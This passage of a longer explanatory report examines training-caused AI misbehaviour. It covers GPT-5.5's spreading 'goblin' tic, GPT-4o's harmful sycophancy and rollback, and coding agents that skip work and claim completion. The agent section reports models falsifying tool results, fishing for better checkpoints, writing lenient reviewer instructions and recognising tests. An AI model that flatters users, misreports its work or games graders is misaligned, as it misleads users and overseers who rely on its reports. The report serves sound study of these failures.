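None of this requires a model that wants to spread its habits. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a commentary on the case, draws on Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else. It argues that narrow optimisation and leakage between contexts need only reward signals and shared parameters. That seems right for the spread of a habit, but the paperclip scenario also needs a system that gathers resources for its goal, and a verbal tic is no evidence of that.

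### The loop through fine-tuning data

Reuse of the model's own outputs gave the habit another route. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the responses that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
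5. The model learns from the examples to produce the word more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

Reuse, unlike transfer, spreads the habit through the training data. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and reinforcement learning raises the Nerdy figure to about 6%. Developers then build a fine-tuning set from one-tenth Nerdy responses, with the Nerdy prompt removed, and nine-tenths ordinary ones. About 0.7% of the examples now mention goblins. A model that copies this mixture will mention goblins in ordinary conversation seven times as often as before, even if reinforcement learning had no effect outside Nerdy and developers have since deleted the reward.

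A model that imitates a fine-tuning set with goblins in 0.7% of its responses should end up using them at about that rate, apart from some drift, so copying alone doesn't make the habit grow without limit. For the loop to amplify the habit, either the reward or a procedure that picks high-scoring responses for the fine-tuning set must favour goblins again on the next pass. Reuse also makes that pass more effective. Under the formula for the average push in reinforcement learning, the same reward advantage acts nearly seven times as strongly on a behaviour at 0.7% as on one at 0.1%.

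Preference data, in which people or models mark the better of two responses, can also pass the habit on. If the preferred responses mention goblins more often than the rejected ones, a later model trained on the comparisons can learn to favour goblins.

### Removing the habit or hiding it

OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points.

| Change | Direct effect | Does it remove the habit? |
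|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy | Users lose the prompt that drew out most goblins | No, the model's weights stay the same |
| Removing the reward | Training stops favouring creature words | It stops one source of growth but doesn't undo earlier learning |
| Filtering training data | Later models have fewer goblins to imitate | It can, in models trained on the filtered data |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | The prompt tells GPT-5.5 to avoid creatures | No, it only discourages expression |

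Retiring the Nerdy setting could greatly reduce goblin mentions without any retraining. If Nerdy users switched to other settings and saw goblin mentions at the average rate there, the total would fall by about two-thirds. The remaining third would come from the same habit, which would still be in the model's weights.

Removing the reward addresses the cause that OpenAI identified, but training then encourages the trait less without penalising it, so a model that already overuses goblins could keep doing so. Filtering goes further, because fine-tuning on the remaining responses works against the habit, but it is hard to choose which words to filter. Most uses of "frog" in the data turned out to be legitimate, so filtering out every mention of an animal would remove useful answers, while a short list could miss the next overused creature. A word filter also cannot catch a trait that passes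 through data that never mentions it.

GPT-5.5 had begun training too early to benefit fully from these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction for Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI explained the habit. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the goblins. PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution", which is fair for GPT-5.5, though in later models the changes to rewards and data address the habit during training.

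An instruction may not even hide a trained habit completely. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. With a prompt that explicitly told it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading. While the model learns a behaviour under one prompt, an added penalty discourages changes to its answers under the default prompt. With this penalty, the two models still mentioned goblins in 61% and 64% of answers under the training prompt, but in only about 5% and 6% under other prompts. A developer could use a similar penalty to train a playful personality without changing the rest of the model. The penalty would not prevent the habit from spreading if the developer later added the playful responses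 to general fine-tuning data.

### Gaps in the explanation

Several consistent findings support OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI reports no experiment in which it trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. That comparison would show how much of the rise the reward caused. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI would also need to compare versions fine-tuned on data with and without creature words, because the published evidence cannot separate the effects of reuse and transfer.

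The audit does not show why responses with goblins scored higher. They may have been more playful in other ways and earned the higher scores for that. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in otherwise identical responses and scoring both versions. If the scores hardly changed, goblins became more common because they tended to appear in playful responses, and rewarding playfulness in a future personality might bring them back.

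The reward explains the habit's growth better than its origin. Reinforcement learning can only reward goblin metaphors that the model already produces, and OpenAI says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. OpenAI connected the habit to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, so the claim that the same reward caused the November rise is an inference.

Outside evidence confirms the habit but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, cites the model-comparison site LM Arena, which saw the rise in its own traffic, where models had no instruction against goblins. The post's author tried to reproduce the habit by asking simple questions ten times each, and mostly failed. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight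 times and GPT-5.5 never did, the reverse of what their everyday use would suggest. The author took this as evidence that training on human feedback was not responsible, but conceded the point when OpenAI published its findings. The questions had asked about goblins or fantasy directly, whereas the habit appeared in metaphors about other things.

It is unclear whether later models still have the habit. GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The GPT-6 models followed in September, but there seems to be no public count of how often either generation mentions goblins. A low count in ordinary ChatGPT use wouldn't show that the habit is gone, since a system prompt could be suppressing the word. A better test would compare the later models with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in long, playful conversations about ordinary subjects, using the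 same prompts and no instruction about creatures.

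## GPT-4o's flattery: a trait that passed pre-launch review

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered people. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear whether or not it is true or good for them. The withdrawal came seven months before OpenAI first counted goblins in ChatGPT's answers.

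Unlike a goblin metaphor, sycophancy can do serious damage. OpenAI said the updated model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

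### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. To prepare one, engineers test many small adjustments to post-training separately, combine them into a single model, and evaluate that model for release. For the April update, they combined changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data, after each change had looked beneficial on its own.

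The feedback change added a reward signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to use this data, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

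Changes that are harmless alone can combine badly because reinforcement learning responds to their total effect. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and three changes raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 points. With any one or two of these changes, the flattering answer still scores lower, and training still discourages flattery. With all three, it leads by 0.1 points, and training starts to encourage flattery. Engineers who tested each change alone would have found nothing wrong unless they had measured flattery and noticed that the frank answer's lead was shrinking.

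These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, and it called its explanation an early assessment. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on the feedback signal. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and report that the company's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

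### User approval as a selection pressure

OpenAI could have expected user ratings to favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced part of it to people's preference for sycophantic answers. Models trained to predict human ratings had learned to score such answers higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to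 each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A reward model that scores corrections higher on most questions can therefore still make a model more sycophantic on the rest.

Their mathematics gives the multiplier in the earlier toy model a precise form. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with a false belief by

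average of *e*^(*βr*) over agreeing answers / average of *e*^(*βr*) over correcting answers

where *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard training pushes for it. If the ratio is above 1, sycophancy increases. Because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, a few flattering answers that users love can push the ratio above 1 even when corrections score better on average.

Another weakness of thumbs data is that the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. A user with a false belief may mark down an answer that corrects it, whereas an independent rater might not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt therefore produce more sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

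The ratings also come too early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Anthropic later studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, looking for cases where the AI's influence might fundamentally compromise a user's own judgement. The potential for severe harm of this kind appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the subject. The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. But Anthropic found that users tended to rate these conversations poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. A reward signal built on early ratings would have favoured the conversations that people later regretted.

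### What each part of the review could detect

The update got through all four parts of OpenAI's review.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI used them to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. A model can do well at mathematics and still praise a hopeless business plan. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process.

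The safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly aimed at malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. With sycophancy, the user means no harm and may be the one hurt. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, which is closer to testing for sycophancy, but a model may answer a question about stopping medication sensibly and still applaud a user who says they have already stopped. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, was for frontier models and risky new products, and OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

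The spot checks, hands-on sessions with expert staff, came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had found the model off, and they report that it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal instructions left out sycophancy but the testers discussed it among themselves. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's managers overruled a vague impression or a correct diagnosis.

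The remaining part was A/B testing, in which a small share of users get the new model and the developer compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Before these tests, the company had narrowed many versions down to a handful that scored high for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

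This result was only partly independent evidence for HH, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked and then tested whether users liked its answers. Flattery would raise both scores, so a good A/B result could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests are a form of selection, because only updates that keep users coming back are released to everyone. It also argues that this selection is weak, since each test supplies only one bit of information (release or don't), and that it probably had not shaped models much by late 2025. That seems right for A/B tests alone. But GPT-4o's A/B test favored the same behavior as the new reward, so it reinforced the bias toward flattery instead of correcting it.

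### Release and rollback

OpenAI's managers had good test results and happy users on one side and the unease of some expert testers on the other. They chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision that OpenAI later called "the wrong call". It reversed course within days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to roll out the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
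- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published its longer account of what had gone wrong.

The rollback removed only what the latest update had added. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but it was also better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI had to keep or reject the model as a whole, so a milder form of the flattery stayed in use. GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

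### How an average can hide concentrated harm

Even a review that measured users' true interests could have approved such an update if it had looked only at the average. Suppose an update makes 98% of conversations slightly better, by 1 point each, and 2% much worse, by 20 points each. The average change is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58

The update passes even though one conversation in 50 has become far worse. The average would turn negative only if the loss in those conversations exceeded 49 points. Spot checks might also miss the problem, since a tester who holds 50 typical conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones.

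Thumbs ratings make this worse. If the users in the bad 2% enjoy being flattered, they will also record a gain of 1 point, and the measured average will be +1. Developers could keep the average from hiding harm by reporting the worst-affected conversations separately, but this works only if the score reflects the harm. When users rate harmful flattery highly, developers need another measure, such as a clinician's judgement or the user's own rating a month later.

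In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in a simulation that training on user feedback can teach a model to behave harmfully towards only a few users. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users described problems such as drug use to a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and hints in their background descriptions set them apart. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

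Williams and colleagues also tried a harm screen, using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in a travel-booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had without the screen. Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones in these experiments. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for the public to notice over a weekend, but a model that flattered only those who responded well to it might have stayed in use much longer.

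### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and planned an optional phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

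This policy is hard to apply to an impression that nobody can yet measure. Testers might feel that something is off whenever a model's tone changes, and a company that stopped for every such complaint would release little. The testers also look more reliable in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates had felt slightly off and turned out fine, so nobody can tell how good a warning the feeling was. Giving a few employees a veto would also select for models that suit their taste. When GPT-5 was released, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and testers who felt the same way might have blocked a safer model.

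Releasing a bad update can do far more harm than holding back a good one for a week. During a delay, users keep the model they already have, but hundreds of millions of people may use a bad update before OpenAI rolls it back, and OpenAI cannot reverse what they have already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI could also have paused the release instead of launching or blocking the update. During the pause, it could have given the old and new models a few hundred prompts in which users sought approval for bad ideas, and counted how often each model gave it. This would have taken little new research, because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions. An impression from experienced testers seems a good enough reason to delay an update briefly and run a targeted test, even if it is a poor reason to abandon the update.

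A test for sycophancy might still have missed it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but asks what the tests would have shown. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, such tests would not have detected any.

### Later launches and measurements

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. In offline tests, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% among paying users.

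Flattery, which had earned extra reward in April, now carried a penalty. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. At a training strength of *β* = 1, that penalty is the logarithm of the ratio given earlier. They have not tested the correction in training, and it depends on a detector that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief, even when the agreement is only implied.

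Training with a detector that recognises only blatant flattery would not penalise the subtle kind. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, welcomes the reduction but warns that, in the long run, training against a specific visible fault may teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. OpenAI doesn't say how closely its offline test resembles the score it used in training. If they are very similar, part of the improvement may be specific to the test. The drop in real traffic is better evidence, but it also depends on what OpenAI's detector counts as flattery.

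Later tests covered more than flattery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had not detailed how it identified problematic exchanges, and that OpenAI itself had warned that future measurements might not be comparable.

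When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 the following month, it published results from tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It also measured undesired responses during A/B testing, which in April had mainly measured approval and use. OpenAI acknowledged that the standard GPT-5.1 model did slightly worse than the October version on both tests, but released it anyway. Even when a test score can block a launch, developers still have to decide how large a decline should do so.

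The commercial incentive to please users remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Anthropic also found sycophancy in its model, Claude. In conversations where people asked for guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user pushed back and in 9% of the rest. Tests with only one question would miss much of this because they leave no chance for the user to push back.

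### Allegations of harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases alone cannot show how much the chatbot contributed. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of them.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the case would go before a jury. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of presenting harmful products as safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency,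 and cite sycophancy as evidence.

The states claim more about intent than the published evidence on the April update supports. A company that keeps whichever version brings people back most often can end up with a manipulative chatbot without anyone planning it. The legal question may then be what OpenAI knew when it chose the HH version, so the disagreement over the testers' warning is important.

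### Harmless or only unclassified

Many instances of GPT-4o's flattery were harmless, such as excessive praise for a poem, but the same tendency led the model to praise a user who had stopped taking medication. The trait was never harmless in the way that a goblin metaphor is. Whether it did harm depended on who was talking to the model and what they did next, and the review did not record either.

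Calling the trait "unclassified" is closer to the truth, but a little generous to OpenAI. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had therefore classified the trait as unwanted. But while users' thumbs-up ratings were rewarding sycophancy, the company had no test or threshold for it, and no one had the authority to stop a launch because of it.

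## Coding agents that oversell their work

A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision, usually reports on its own work. If nobody checks that work closely, an exaggerated report may score better than an accurate one. GPT-4o's flattery won approval in a similar way, from users who could not easily tell that an answer was bad for them.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, mostly on long tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

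### What Greenblatt saw

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where missing work is hard to spot at a glance. Its final message often contained a long list of achievements, sometimes with check marks, and played down or didn't mention what it had skipped. Opus 4.6 did this less often. Greenblatt attributes the improvement mostly to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), since the problem tends to start late in a long job.

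In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible, and it did no testing. The existing tests passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of the job, again without mentioning the rest.

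Such admissions were typical. Greenblatt says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, though one of his examples comes close. To stop the agent from quitting early, he let it exit only after it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed the task and a checklist. It sometimes wrote the sentence when that was not true.

The evidence is mainly the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, plus other people's impressions, with no systematic count. Greenblatt also uses these models in an unusual way, often giving them very difficult tasks and often running them in automated systems that direct many agents for long periods. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. His account is good evidence that it exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

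### Why training might reward it

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is the way developers score hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning:

1. The grader, which may be a person or another model, cannot verify every part of the work, so its score depends partly on how complete the work looks.
2. A failed attempt at a hard part is easy to see and costs reward, while a quiet omission often costs nothing.
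3. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, including the omission and the silence about it.
4. The habit carries over to real use.

Suppose a hypothetical job has one difficult part, which the agent has an even chance of getting right. The grader gives 10 points for work that looks complete, 6 for a visibly failed attempt, and 7 if the agent admits to skipping the part. It catches a hidden omission one time in five, and then gives only 4 points.

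| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attempts the difficult part | 8 |
| Skips it and admits this | 7 |
| Skips it and says nothing | 8.8 |

Quietly leaving something out scores best on average, even though it gets the harshest penalty when the grader catches it. An honest attempt would score better only if the grader caught more than a third of hidden omissions. On a task with a reliable automatic test, the grader would catch nearly all of them, and their average score would fall to about 4. The same scoring rule therefore discourages the habit when work is easy to check and encourages it when work is hard to check.

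Training may also have rewarded agents for stopping early. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled up. Greenblatt suggests that long outputs may have lowered reward in training, or that agents that ran out of context may have failed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible explanation in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent that had learned to claim completion would then look honest until it was given a long, tedious job, where doing the work takes much more effort but claiming to have done it still takes little. A better grader would not fix this unless developers also trained on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but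 they note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, which fits Greenblatt's explanation.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking. On many kinds of task, the AI tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. This resembles the fitness-seeking described earlier, but the AI pursues apparent success on the task instead of reward or its own selection.

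He suspects that most of this behaviour comes from a messy collection of habits that were rewarded in training, rather than from a coherent hidden goal. Something like motivated reasoning may add to it, with the model talking itself into a convenient conclusion. The behaviour he saw was inconsistent, which fits this view. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent would invent time constraints or call the gap a documented limitation, but it was much more responsive when a human user only hinted at the same gap. An AI with a well-organised plan to look successful would presumably not reveal what it was doing the first time someone asked.

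That is weaker evidence than it seems, because training may also reward honest answers to direct questions. An AI that consistently pursued reward could then exaggerate in its reports and admit it when asked. An experiment like the earlier one on o3's beliefs about its grader could help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why review can miss the problem

Developers can most easily test work that a program can mark, which is where overselling is least likely to be rewarded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that many evaluations of AI's ability to do research are limited to narrow, verifiable tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with hidden tests and confirmed 13 over-claims, in experiments that included 504 steps of coding work. Some of these over-claims were debatable. In one, the agent began its message by saying it had implemented both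 functions, then admitted that its own tests were failing.

When a program can't grade the work, a developer can ask a second AI to review it. Greenblatt finds this helpful but unreliable. Reviewers often believe a persuasive write-up, occasionally even after he has told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place. Agents that choose their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that make the review more lenient. Agents that cheat also tend to praise their own work, so a reviewer's score can be a poor measure of actual progress. With reviews and prompts tailored to his own projects, Greenblatt solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

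Staff might notice what the tests miss, as the testers of GPT-4o did, but only if they use the model for the kind of work that brings out the habit. Anthropic reports that its employees used Opus 4.6 before release largely for ordinary engineering. An automated monitor checked about a tenth of the model's actions and found some reckless behaviour, such as using login credentials it had no permission to use, but nothing that Anthropic considered more worrying. That result is weak evidence of how the model would behave on a research project that runs unattended for days.

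### Anthropic's account of the same models

Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 in its system card as "a well-aligned model" with about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5. Both models often seemed "pretty misaligned" to Greenblatt, much more so than he would have expected from their system cards.

The two accounts differ more in their verdicts than in substance. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 is sometimes deceptive on difficult agent tasks, for instance by falsifying the results of tools that fail. It measured "misrepresenting work completion" in two ways, with opposite results. In a week of real conversations in January 2026, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic then took conversations in which older models had misrepresented their work and had both Opus models answer the same messages afresh, and Opus 4.6 did better.

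The second method can find faults only in situations where an older model went wrong. Anthropic adds that it often can't score a model that asks a question or uses a tool earlier than the original model did, which could bias the comparison. The first method seems closer to what users experience, but it covers only conversations from Claude's website and app that users had rated or harm classifiers had flagged. Users who never discover that part of the work is missing have no reason to complain about it, and an optimistic progress report is unlikely to trigger a harm classifier.

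Greenblatt attributes the difference in verdicts partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to Anthropic's reliance on its own metrics and internal experience. He thinks these don't fully explain it and that commercial incentives to understate problems may also contribute. Outsiders can't easily test whether such incentives played a role, but Anthropic did publish a result that made its new model look worse than the old one, which is weak evidence against the idea.

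### Limited ability as an explanation

Some of these failures may be honest mistakes. An agent that replaces a hard requirement with an easier one may not have understood the requirement, and Greenblatt accepts that he often can't tell whether it did.

In one case, an agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions contained the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem. It identified the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues. That question may have prompted the agent to look for flaws for the first time, so its answer doesn't show that it had found the flaw earlier.

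In a case that is harder to excuse, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers, and the script printed errors showing it had failed. The agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt later found that the machines didn't work properly, and it turned out that the agent knew about the failure.

An agent may leave a job unfinished because of limited ability, but reporting that part of the job is missing takes much less ability. Smyth and colleagues built a test around this difference, asking 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers then compared the reports with records of what the agents had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even a single line found only in that file. They had also planted defects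 in the files to see what incomplete reviews would miss.

| Outcome | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed full coverage | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were misleading. The agents that reported gaps in their reviews missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further.

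Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Telling agents to split the work among subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job) led to more complete reviews, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. Both results suggest that greater ability alone won't solve the problem. Ability may still play some part, since an agent could lose track of which files it has opened. The percentages apply only to demanding reviews, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

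### Greenblatt's predictions

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to getting useful work from AIs. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. These odds apply to tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a newer model could handle all his old projects honestly without showing whether his predictions were right.

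He expected the easily noticed forms to disappear first, because they annoy paying customers and developers can measure them. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting tasks early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

Anthropic's later system cards support the first part. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest in agentic work and much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, puts that model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. However, Sonnet 4.6 is not one of the models Greenblatt described.

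But developers can check a code summary against the code, so this is the kind of progress he expected first. Agents' reports on open-ended research are much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human method, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made their results look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

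Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups contained no direct untruths about this but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better by building on the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but didn't mention where the idea came from. Owen and Bye cannot say how much of this was intentional cheating and how much confusion.

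*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5 and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and stated guesses as facts. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI, though an integrity defect is not necessarily overselling.

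The file reviews complicate Greenblatt's prediction because they are not hard to check in the usual sense. Anyone with the agent's records can see which files it opened. Yet in September 2026 Fable 5 misled the user in about 75% of its incomplete reviews, and the GPT-5.6 models did so in 94% of theirs. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims like o3's by adding impossible tasks to its training and rewarding honest admissions of failure. It reported that this helped, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users about long reviews. A fault that is easy to check can still survive if the grader sees only the final report, so Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing the report with the full record of the agent's work.

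The system-card results may also overstate the progress, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

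The year covered by Greenblatt's forecast ends in April 2027. On this evidence, overselling looks unlikely to be virtually eliminated by then, though it could still be greatly reduced, particularly in ordinary coding. His forecast that it would last longest in open-ended work has held up well so far.

### Mild in one task, serious when people rely on it

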